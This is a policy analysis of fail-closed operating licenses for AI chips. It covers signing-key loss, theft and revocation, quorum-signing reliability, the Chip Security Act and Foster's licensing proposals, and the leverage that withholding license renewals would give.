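If the license key is destroyed, nobody can sign new licenses, so every chip that depends on the key stops permanently when its allowance runs out. A longer reserve would only postpone this.

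Losing the manufacturer's firmware key would be more dangerous than either case suggests. In Petrie's design, the license check is part of the firmware, so a thief with the key could sign firmware that skips the check or stops lawful chips from working. Petrie adds that the thief might not need the key if an employee of the manufacturer were willing to help. Carmakers face the same risk. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security hardware in vehicles, warns that an attacker with a stolen signing key could put malicious but validly signed firmware into cars on a large scale.

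The 2025 design is less exposed because its license checks are built into the circuits, so bad firmware could not remove them. But Petrie suggests that a small processor on the chip could carry nonces and licenses to and from the security blocks, and bad firmware on that processor might still stop a lawful chip from working.

### Backups, vaults and batches

Petrie's 2025 paper recommends protecting the license key from destruction with encrypted backups in several distant places. The authority would keep the key in certified hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign data without releasing the key, and would strictly control who could enter the rooms that hold them. The modules and access controls would also protect against theft. Petrie recommends quorum signing and separate keys for different batches of chips to protect against theft alone.

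All of this is standard practice, but the protections against loss and theft partly conflict. Suppose an authority keeps three copies of a key, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of destruction during the chips' lifetime. The chance of losing all three is one in a million. If each copy also has a 1% chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least one is:

1 − 0.99^3 ≈ 3%

The backups have made permanent loss very unlikely but tripled the risk of theft. Encrypting them reduces that risk, but the authority must then never lose the means of decrypting them.

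Using a separate key for each batch of chips limits the damage from one theft but doesn't reduce the average damage. If one key covers a million chips and has a 1% chance of theft, the expected number of chips affected is 10,000. With ten keys that each cover 100,000 chips and have the same 1% chance of theft, the expected number is still 10,000. The chance of at least one theft rises to 9.6%, but each theft affects only a tenth of the chips. This is worthwhile for a government that fears losing control of all the chips at once, provided that it stores the keys separately.

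Strict access controls can also lock out authorized people. The Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, relies on a root key that its keepers use only in formal ceremonies about four times a year. In February 2020, they postponed a ceremony in California for four days because a safe would not open and a locksmith had to drill it. The delay did not interrupt service because each ceremony produces signatures for the following quarter.

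An authority using Petrie's firmware design could work in much the same way, since it can sign licenses in advance and lock the key away again. The main 2025 design does not allow this, because each license has to respond to a new nonce. The modules that hold the key would have to serve requests day and night, which would leave it much more exposed than a key kept in a safe that somebody opens four times a year.

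### How many signers to require

Under quorum signing, a license is valid only if a set number of independent parties have signed it. Petrie's 2024 paper gives two-thirds of the approved regulators as an example. The right number depends on whether the authority worries more about missing signers or stolen keys.

Suppose that each signer is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. A single signer then causes 1% downtime, or 3.65 days a year. If there are five signers and all must sign, one absence is enough to stop everything:

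1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

That is 18 days a year, so adding signers has made the system nearly five times less reliable. If any three of the five are enough, signing stops only when at least three are missing at once:

10 × 0.01^3 × 0.99^2 + 5 × 0.01^4 × 0.99 + 0.01^5 ≈ 0.001%

That is about five minutes a year.

The calculation for theft is similar. Assume that each signer's key has an independent 1% chance of theft over the chips' lifetime. A thief needs all five keys under a five-of-five rule but only three under a three-of-five rule.

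| Signatures required | Chance that the authority cannot sign at a given moment | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.00000001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 4.9% |

Requiring three of five signatures protects well against both loss and theft, because three signers must be missing to block a license and three keys must be stolen to forge one. In general, if k of n parties must sign, n − k + 1 absences block a license. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG series, gives the number of votes that a state needs to block a rule as n − k, which is one too few. In a three-of-five vote, two refusals still leave the three votes needed to pass the rule.

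The same paper suggests that a signed license from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip (the one-of-five rule in the table). This is excellent for availability, and all the states would have to agree before they could disable anyone's chips. But the least careful state's key would be as useful to a thief as the best-protected one.

A two-day reserve would cover most brief faults whatever the quorum. A quorum is more valuable when an absence is permanent. Under a three-of-five rule, the authority can lose two keys forever and still sign licenses. All three remaining signers must then be available, and if each is unavailable 1% of the time, the authority will be unable to sign about 3% of the time. It has to replace the lost keys to be able to tolerate absences again.

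A quorum of three parties who each sign separately would also raise the 2 billion signatures a day in Petrie's example to 6 billion, and each security block would have to check three signatures instead of one. Petrie does not estimate how much larger that would make the block.

### Signers that fail together

The estimate of five minutes a year is too optimistic because it assumes that the signers fail independently. They might all use the same model of security module or the same signing software. Google's faulty quota check crashed Service Control in every region within seconds, and Ericsson's expired certificate disrupted networks in several countries on the same morning. Spreading the systems across regions or countries did not help because they all had the same fault.

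Even a rare shared fault causes more downtime than all the independent ones. If a shared fault disables all five signers at once 0.1% of the time, downtime under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.001% to 0.101%, or from five minutes a year to almost nine hours. Adding a sixth or seventh signer with the same software would hardly change this. The same applies to theft, because a flaw in one model of security module could expose every key stored in modules of that model.

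A mathematical breakthrough could have an even wider effect. Someone who found a way to forge signatures for the algorithm that all the signers use, possibly with a quantum computer, would not need to steal any keys, so vaults and backups would not help. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the flexHEG series, recommends algorithms that should resist quantum computers, partly because AI could speed up progress in building them. Petrie proposes using several algorithms on each chip.

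Governments can also fail together for political reasons. If three of the five signers are close allies, a war or a diplomatic crisis could close all three signing offices in the same week, even if none of them deliberately withheld signatures. Allies also tend to share suppliers and secrets, so one spy may be able to reach several keys. Choosing signers from rival blocs would make their failures more independent, but would probably make it harder for them to agree.

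The third flexHEG paper offers a sensible way to handle disagreement over the firmware that contains the rules a chip enforces. All the approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must sign a new version. Because each version expires, every device would stop if the approvers could not agree on the next one. To prevent this, the paper proposes letting a smaller number of approvers, perhaps a majority, extend the life of the current version.

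If each of five approvers is again absent 1% of the time, new rules would be blocked 4.9% of the time, but extensions only 0.001% of the time. It seems right that changing the rules should be harder than keeping chips running. But a few approvers could secretly extend an old version for their own data centers after everyone had agreed on stricter rules. The paper suggests that chips could report which version they are running, or that each approver's signing device could number its signatures so that it could not approve two conflicting versions.

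### Retiring a stolen key

An authority that discovers a theft will want to revoke the stolen key, meaning that chips should no longer accept licenses signed with it. In Petrie's firmware design this is possible because the authority's public key is part of the firmware. Petrie doesn't describe the procedure, but the design implies these steps:

1. The authority creates a new pair of keys.
2. The manufacturer puts the new public key into a firmware update and signs it.
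3. The owner installs the update and raises the chip's minimum firmware version, so that the old firmware will no longer start.
4. The authority issues new licenses signed with the new key.

Installing the firmware update that revokes the old key can idle a lawful owner's chip. The restart erases the balance on the chip's meter, and the new firmware rejects any spare licenses because they carry the old signature. The chip then stays idle until a new license arrives. The owner can avoid this by storing a new license on the chip before the restart, but only if the authority has issued it in time. If the authority announces the revocation before it is ready to sign new licenses, the chips of the owners who comply fastest could be idle within hours.

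A smuggler would not install the update that revokes a stolen key. The old firmware would still accept licenses signed with that key, so revocation would affect every chip except the ones the authority most wanted to stop. FlexHEG's expiring firmware partly solves this, because a chip that misses the update stops working when its current version expires, whatever licenses it has.

Revoking a signing key can harm honest customers, as it did in the case of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued web certificates. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's websites. Browser makers responded by rejecting everything DigiNotar had signed, including its customers' genuine certificates, some of which belonged to Dutch government websites. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week so that officials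 had time to replace the government's certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt before the end of September.

The week's delay left Dutch users exposed to the fraudulent certificates for longer, but the government evidently preferred that to losing its own services. A licensing authority could make a similar choice by letting chips accept both the old and new keys for a while. The thief's licenses would also keep working until that period ended.

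FlexHEG is more flexible because an update can change the list of parties who may sign later updates, which the parties could use to replace a stolen or lost key. But if all approvers must sign and one approver's key is destroyed, no new update can get all the signatures, including one to replace that key. Chips could keep running on extensions, but their rules could never change. The second flexHEG paper allows different kinds of update to need different numbers of signatures, so its designers could avoid this problem by requiring fewer signatures to replace a signer.

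### A public key that cannot change

In Petrie's 2025 design, the factory wires the authority's public key permanently into each security block, so nobody can ever replace it. Petrie chose to hardwire the key because writing it into the chip after manufacture could let someone write the wrong one, by accident or on purpose.

If a thief stole this key, the authority could not make the chips reject it. The authority could only stop signing with the key, which would shut down the lawful owners while the thief's customers carried on. The reasonable course would be to keep signing and accept that the affected chips would be beyond its control until they wore out. New chips could have a new key, but Petrie notes that hardware takes years to design and make, and longer to replace what is already in use.

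If the authority lost every copy of the signing key, the manufacturer could rescue chips that use the firmware design with an update containing a new public key. Chips that use the 2025 design would permanently stop working when their allowances ran out.

The paper has no procedure for revoking or replacing a key. It offers prevention (the backups, modules, quorum and batches) and a mixture of security blocks that rely on different secrets. The mixture protects against theft, because a thief with the signing key still cannot satisfy blocks that use shared secrets. But it increases the risk of loss, because the authority needs all of those secrets too. If a chip has three kinds of block and the authority has a 1% chance of losing the secrets for each, the chance that the chip becomes useless is about 3%.

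Some of these secrets are also large. Each block that doesn't use cryptography shares 10,000 bits with the authority, so if a million chips each had 100 such blocks, the authority would have to protect 125 gigabytes of secret data. A signing key takes up only a few dozen bytes, but losing the data for one chip would be as irreversible as losing a signing key.

This seems a serious weakness in a design whose security goals include not blocking legitimate use. Carmakers often use a root key to authorize intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. They can then keep the root key locked away and replace an intermediate key more easily. Petrie does not discuss such a hierarchy for licenses.

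### Why operators put off changing keys

Key rotation means replacing keys on a schedule, whether or not anyone has stolen them. It limits how long a stolen key is useful, which matters because a theft can go unnoticed for years. But each rotation could cause an outage, and an operator who has suffered one may stop rotating keys.

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens, the signed files that prove a user's identity to an online service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that they broke into the email of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. One victim was Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department enforces the chip export controls.

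Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It still changed keys of this type by hand, and in 2021 it stopped changing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key was still active. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but another flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business accounts too.

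The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June, using a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, eight days after the department reported the problem. The company investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key and still did not know nine months later. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked.

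A licensing authority would have more reason than Microsoft to fear replacing its signing keys, because a mistake could stop data centers. A theft would also be harder to notice. The State Department could see strange activity in its own mailboxes, but a smuggler running chips on forged licenses has no reason to report anything. Once Microsoft knew about the theft, it could reject the stolen key on its own servers within days, whereas a licensing authority would have to change the public key in chips that belong to other people, including some chips in buildings with no internet connection.

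### The Secure Boot changeover of 2026

Microsoft has had to replace the certificates that Secure Boot relies on in Windows computers. The original certificates date from 2011 and began to expire in June 2026. Microsoft had replacements from 2023, so the old and new certificates overlapped by about three years.

Most personal computers were due to receive the new certificates automatically. On 24 June, Microsoft's *Best practices for deploying Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) told administrators that many individuals and organizations had finished and that others were close behind. Five days later, according to its announcement log, Microsoft published advice for people who were "prevented from updating." In July, Microsoft blocked the update on some Windows 11 machines because it was failing on some devices. *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins,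 2026) reported that some older computers might never be able to install the new certificate because they could not get updates through their manufacturers.

All four of the 2011 Secure Boot certificates had expired by late October, according to Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026). Computers without the replacement certificates still started. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that these computers also keep receiving ordinary Windows updates but miss new protections for the startup process, so they become less secure over time.

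The changeover was therefore fairly harmless, even though some machines missed it. With fail-closed licenses, those machines would have stopped working. Owners of AI chips are fewer and better staffed than owners of personal computers, so an authority could expect to reach a larger share of them. But if a chip's manufacturer has ended support or gone out of business, the chip might have no way to get firmware with a new public key. The authority would then have to choose between keeping an old key in service for that chip and letting it stop working.

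Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* that Microsoft's next rotation will replace the certificates behind Windows Update during 2027, and that the company has urged users to prepare. The stakes are higher this time because a computer that misses the change could lose the channel that would normally deliver the repair, much as Logitech's apps did.

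## What lawmakers and companies have proposed

These problems with keys are still hypothetical for AI chips, because no law requires operating licenses. Representative Bill Foster has twice announced plans for similar licenses, in May 2025 and November 2026. The main bill Congress has considered in the meantime, the Chip Security Act, is about checking where exported chips are. Its wording does not ban kill switches, although its supporters claim it does.

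### The boot lock

In October 2023, the Commerce Department asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large models, but it set no terms for the people who would own such hardware.

According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, planned a bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write binding rules. The rules would cover verifying where chips are after they are sold and preventing them from starting up unless they are properly licensed under the export controls.

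Foster had designed chips in his earlier career as a particle physicist. He argued that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed to track them, and independent experts agreed. The boot lock would be harder to build, and he wanted to start asking chip companies how they would do it.

A boot lock would make an export license almost an operating license. Somebody would have to convert each BIS decision into a file or registry entry that the chip could check, and a clerical error at that step could leave a lawful chip unable to start.

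An outage might do less harm under a boot lock than under expiring licenses, because a chip that is already running needs nothing from the authority. Suppose that a chip needs a fresh answer every time it starts, and that each chip at a site has a 1% chance of restarting on any given day. A four-day outage would then stop:

1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 4% of the chips

The earlier example of weekly licenses with a two-day reserve gave 29%. A boot lock might also be enough to catch smuggled chips, since a smuggler has to switch a chip off to move it. It would work poorly for halting a dangerous training run, however, because the authority would have to wait for the chips to restart.

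### The Chip Security Act as Cotton introduced it

Three days after the Reuters article, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act. Transformer lists Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, among the sponsors of the House version.

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) kept the first half of Foster's plan. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Export license holders would also have to promptly tell BIS of any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

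The bill left out the boot lock, but Section 4(b) gave the Commerce Department a year to assess further mechanisms, in coordination with the Defense Department. These included "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a description that fits both boot locks and operating licenses.

If the department had found any such mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require that mechanism on exported chips within two years. It could therefore have imposed operating licenses within about three years without another vote in Congress, and the licenses would have applied to lawful buyers too.

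### The June 2026 version

In June 2026, Huizenga proposed a much longer version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to this bill because it passes almost every year. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may vote on, so filing one does not guarantee a vote.

The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) no longer requires location signals. An exporter could instead rely on regular inspections, or on a company that the Commerce Department trusts, usually an American one, regularly stating that it still controls all its chips. The department could accept other methods if they showed with significant confidence that nobody had diverted the chip. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

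| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Any reliable check for diversion within one year |
| Methods of disabling chips | The study must cover ways to modify how illicit chips function | Not listed, but the study must cover any other method the department finds appropriate |
| Further mechanisms | The department must require those it finds appropriate | The department may require them |
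| Clause on kill switches | None | Yes |
| Waiver | None | Yes, after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Help for owners during a fault | None | Time to verify or repair the check before a report to BIS |

The later mechanisms, which the amendment calls "enhanced," could take years to arrive. If the amendment became law at the end of 2026, the first review of possible enhancements would be due by the end of 2028 and the last by the end of 2031. The department would have up to two years after each review to impose new requirements, so the last requirements could come as late as the end of 2033.

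### Whether the kill-switch clause is a ban

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill of that name against critics, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. It paraphrases the relevant clause as saying that nobody may construe the bill as requiring kill switches.

Under the narrower June wording, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a chip from working outside an approved area). An operating license would clearly hinder a chip's functionality.

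Because the clause uses the word "direct," it means that the Secretary of Commerce need not require a kill switch, but it does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring one.

This matters because the amendment's provision on enhanced mechanisms gives the Secretary a broad choice. The definition of a chip security mechanism covers any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, and the four kinds of check are only examples. A Secretary who wanted operating licenses could argue that they meet this definition and that the section permits them without directing anyone to adopt them.

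A court might, however, doubt that Congress would name kill switches specifically if it meant to leave the Secretary free to require them. The June version also dropped the original bill's reference to modifying how chips function, and its main requirement is to detect diversion. These are good reasons to expect the department to avoid kill switches, at least at first, but a buyer who plans to use a chip for five years would want more assurance.

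The rest of the amendment doesn't provide one. Another clause leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact. BIS already attaches conditions to export licenses, so it could try to make an operating license one of those conditions. The amendment doesn't settle whether existing law would allow that.

American owners have better protection. The clause on chips inside the United States uses the same weak word, "direct," but the requirements cover only chips exported or transferred abroad. A manufacturer might still build one design for every market, and if that design used something like Petrie's hardwired security blocks, chips in the United States would need licenses too.

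Congress could bring the clause much closer to a ban by changing a few words, for example to "nothing in this section authorizes the Secretary to require" such mechanisms. It would also have to decide whether the limit applied to the Secretary's other powers.

### The objections

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. But Foster told the magazine that the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

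One lawmaker's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence that location verification is feasible, but there is other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software for location verification "technically feasible to develop," and points to prototypes that work on the H100. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version by December 2025. This makes it hard to argue that a rough location check is infeasible.

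The objection that the technology is untested is better. Trade groups want it validated on a global scale before the law takes effect. The Action Fund replies that these groups oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology won't work. This reply is convincing if a failed check leads only to an inquiry, since officials can learn from mistakes as they go. It would be much less convincing for a boot lock or an operating license, where each mistake could stop a lawful owner's chip from working.

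The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that opposes the bill, is more worried about what might follow location verification. It argues that section 4(b) of the original version could put a kill switch in every advanced American chip, and cites RAND's offline licensing as a sign that policymakers might want one. An attacker who learned to exploit the mechanism could disable large numbers of chips. The Center warns that lives could be at risk if such chips were used in health care or critical infrastructure and the systems around them could not shut down safely or switch to a backup. Older chips might remain vulnerable even after the weakness was fixed in newer ones.

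The Center compares the plan to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the following year, and only one commercial phone used it. Supporters of the bill answer that Clipper needed special hardware and secret algorithms, whereas a location check could be an open software update that cannot read anyone's data. A chip would keep working normally even after someone moved it to another country.

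The Action Fund is right that a location check is neither a Clipper chip nor a kill switch, but that doesn't answer the Center's main objection, which is to the mechanisms that the Commerce Department could add later. The June version reduces the risk of such additions without removing it.

The Center also doubts that location data would be very useful. A chip in Singapore might belong to an American cloud company or a Chinese shell company, and measuring a signal's delay wouldn't reveal which. The Action Fund itself claims an accuracy of only about 50 miles. This does limit what the bill can achieve, but BIS would still learn which chips had left the country where they were supposed to be.

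Both sides expect their position to help American exports. The Center fears that slower chips with extra security risks would push foreign buyers toward Chinese suppliers. Its concern about foreign reactions has some basis, since Chinese regulators referred to the American tracking proposals when they summoned Nvidia in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Supporters think the government could allow more exports to friendly countries if it could check where the chips ended up. This seems plausible for inspections and location checks, but less so for operating licenses, which would make every foreign buyer depend on an American decision each time a license ran out.

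The June version would let air-gapped data centers use inspections or company statements instead of location signals. This gives supporters a good answer to trade groups, which object that such sites cannot exchange those signals.

### Foster's new plan and Nvidia's program

Foster returned to his earlier idea in the interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026. He intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). A chip would have to show a valid license before connecting.

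Of these American proposals, this is the closest to the licensing schemes of CNAS, RAND and Petrie. Its reach depends on what "connect" means. If it means connecting to other chips, a single GPU could still run without a license but could not join a large training cluster. If it means connecting to the internet, an air-gapped site might escape the rule. Foster would also have to decide who issues the licenses and whether they expire while a chip is running. If they don't expire during operation, his plan would resemble the boot lock of 2025, and most chips could keep working through a short outage.

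Foster expects recent events to put political pressure on chip companies to verify where their chips are. Nvidia moved in that direction on 30 November, when it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. A year earlier, Nvidia had planned its location software as an optional update. A Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the program as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

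Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board. It is applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide and wants Congress to give them a firmer legal basis. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expects consequences for Nvidia's partners, particularly those in Malaysia and Singapore.

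The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to pressure from Congress. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just returned to the job and was due to testify that week (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). In October, the company had still described the diversion of its chips as insignificant. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

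Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement goes further than its earlier optional software, but it doesn't shut chips down. The announcement includes no deadline and no penalty for a cloud company that refuses. Nvidia could presumably decline to sell that company more chips, but those already installed would keep running.

### The defense bill in early December

The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing in 2026 was through the defense bill for the 2027 fiscal year. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the full House approved the bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared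 the House bill with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

By 12 November, lawmakers were considering three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, for the Senate's version of the defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed chip measures on 3 December. His support matters because Cotton's original bill had gone to that committee. The Chip Security Act was not law as of 5 December. If Congress leaves it out of the defense bill and does not pass it separately, supporters will have to introduce a new bill when the next Congress meets in January 2027.

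Scott's committee also authorized a subpoena on 3 December for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in case he did not agree to appear on 17 December. Under the June version of the act, the Secretary would choose any enhanced mechanisms and decide on waivers.

### The missing rules on outages

Neither version of the Chip Security Act requires a mechanism that could stop a chip, so it is understandable that neither has rules for an outage that stops lawful chips. But both would let the Commerce Department add mechanisms later, and neither sets conditions to protect owners if one of those mechanisms can stop a chip.

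The closest provision to such a condition is a phrase in the June version about reports to BIS. The department could require a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, but would have to take into account "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. This is sensible because a broken location server would make every chip that relied on it fail the check at once, and without this allowance BIS could receive thousands of useless reports.

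The same phrase would be too vague for operating licenses, because an owner with a two-day reserve would need to know whether a "reasonable" repair took two days or twenty.

Both versions also require the department to study how reliable further mechanisms would be and how they would affect performance. The department could use those studies to estimate how often a mechanism would stop a lawful chip by mistake. Neither version sets a maximum error rate, so the department could publish a high estimate and still require the mechanism.

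The bills set no standard for how well the licensing service must work, not even a limit on how long a single outage can last. They also don't require the authority to give owners notice before maintenance, a change of keys or a decision to refuse a license. A few days' notice would let an owner load spare licenses, save unfinished work or move it to other machines.

The waiver in the June version would come too late to help. Before using it, the Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. The Secretary would also have to show that other export-control powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips that lack such mechanisms. Congress would then have to receive at least 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. In the weekly-license example, every chip would have stopped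 three weeks before the waiver could take effect.

Appeals would be slow, so an owner who was wrongly refused a license could win one after the chips had stopped. The June version adopts the administrative procedures of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts decisions from the usual federal law on challenging agencies in court. Owners could still use BIS's internal appeal process, but an appeal there does not normally suspend the decision.

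The cost of such a mistake could be large. If GPUs rent for $2 an hour, a site with 100,000 of them loses this much for each day that they are all idle:

100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million

Neither version of the bill makes anyone liable for that loss or provides compensation. An owner would have to rely on general law, which allows some claims against the federal government for negligence but excludes many that arise from policy decisions. If a manufacturer issued the licenses instead, the owner's rights would depend largely on the sales contract, and a small buyer might have little power to negotiate its terms.

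Foster's 2027 bill would be the natural place for these rules, because it would make permission to operate a legal requirement from the start. Reuters' description of his 2025 plan and the accounts of his 2026 interview don't include any such rules. Nvidia has less need for them while its Fleet Intelligence tool only monitors chips, but it would need similar terms if it ever made a chip's operation depend on the tool.

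## Refusing licenses as a means of pressure, and attacks that block them

A government that signs operating licenses could pressure buyers by threatening to withhold renewals from a company or country until it got something in return, such as a trade concession. An outside attacker who blocked delivery of the licenses would have similar leverage over the owners.

### Why the power to renew gives leverage

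An export ban stops a buyer from getting more chips, whereas refusing to renew a license disables chips the buyer has already paid for. The authority doesn't have to seize anything or get the buyer's cooperation, because the chips stop working when their allowances run out.

The strength of the threat depends mostly on how long the buyer would need to replace the chips. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips with nine days of allowance left, and would need a year to install chips from another supplier. It would have no computing for 356 days. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, that is a loss of:

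356 days × $4.8 million a day ≈ $1.7 billion

A 30-day allowance would cover almost any outage, but in a long dispute it would reduce the loss only to about $1.6 billion. The company would lose much less, about $390 million, if it could install a second supplier's chips within 90 days.

The authority may never need to carry out its threat to refuse licenses. It could also apply pressure gradually, for example by moving a buyer from monthly to daily licenses, which would shrink the buyer's reserve without stopping any chips.

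Operating licenses are unusually suited to pressure because the authority can single out one owner. Petrie and colleagues contrast them with a ruleset, a list of limits that generally applies to every chip and is therefore hard to turn against a particular company. Location locks fall between the two. Whoever runs the servers that confirm a chip's position can decide where chips may run, but can't pick out one owner's chips if the chips contact the servers anonymously. Petrie and colleagues recommend this anonymity but concede that an operator could refuse to answer any chip that doesn't identify itself.

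### Hubs and chokepoints

Political scientists call this kind of power weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

The idea comes from Farrell and Newman (2019), who studied the global networks that carry money, information and goods. These networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because businesses save money by using the hub that everyone else uses. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. The state can then collect information about the hub's users, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut some of them off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

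One of Farrell and Newman's two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used information from SWIFT against groups that financed terrorists. In 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks, according to a Lawfare review of a later book on the subject. In the other case, the internet, Farrell and Newman find that the United States could obtain information from the hubs on its territory but lacked the domestic institutions it needed to have other states cut off.

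An American licensing authority for AI chips would meet all of their conditions:

- **A hub.** SWIFT became a hub because banks found it useful. The authority would be one by design, since no chip could run without it.
- **Legal authority.** The United States has jurisdiction over the companies that design most of the chips, and might sign the licenses itself.
- **Domestic institutions.** BIS already decides who may receive advanced chips and can refuse applications.
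- **Information.** The registry would show who owns how many chips. If renewal required proof that a chip had used its last license, the authority would also learn how busy each owner was.
- **Exclusion.** The authority could cut off an owner by not renewing.

Refusing licenses might give even more leverage than cutting a bank off from SWIFT. The bank can look for slower ways to send its messages, but a chip that accepts only one authority's signature has no other source of licenses.

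Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye offer an older, more reassuring view of interdependence, arguing that dependence usually runs both ways and that rival hubs emerge over time. American chip companies do want foreign customers, and China is building up its own suppliers. Farrell and Newman reply that established networks are hard to change in the short to medium term, although they may change in the longer term.

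Both views seem right about AI chips, but for different purchases. A buyer can choose another supplier for its next data center, which limits what the authority can demand from future customers. But the buyer would still need licenses for the chips it has already installed. The authority's leverage would therefore be greatest just after a large purchase and would decline as the chips aged.

### China and the H20

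Buyers have already reacted to the possibility of such pressure. The clearest case is the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits. In mid-July 2025, Nvidia said the US government would let it resume H20 sales after a three-month halt. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what the regulator called serious security issues.

*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence. American researchers and lawmakers had proposed such features, but their proposals don't show that the H20 contained them.

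Nvidia replied within a week, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that the chips had any such features. The post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argued against adding them. Nvidia said good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can disable a system. It argued that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could look for and the owner could not remove. Nvidia warned that this would damage trust in American technology, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

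Nvidia's objection to secret backdoors and to controls that work without the user's knowledge does not apply to the published licensing designs, because a buyer would know about the license from the start. Quorum signing would also prevent any single signer from stopping the chips. The concern about a single point of failure is still valid, since even a well-run quorum can depend on one registry or one firmware key. The parking brake comparison is, if anything, too mild for an operating license, because the driver would need the dealer's permission again every week.

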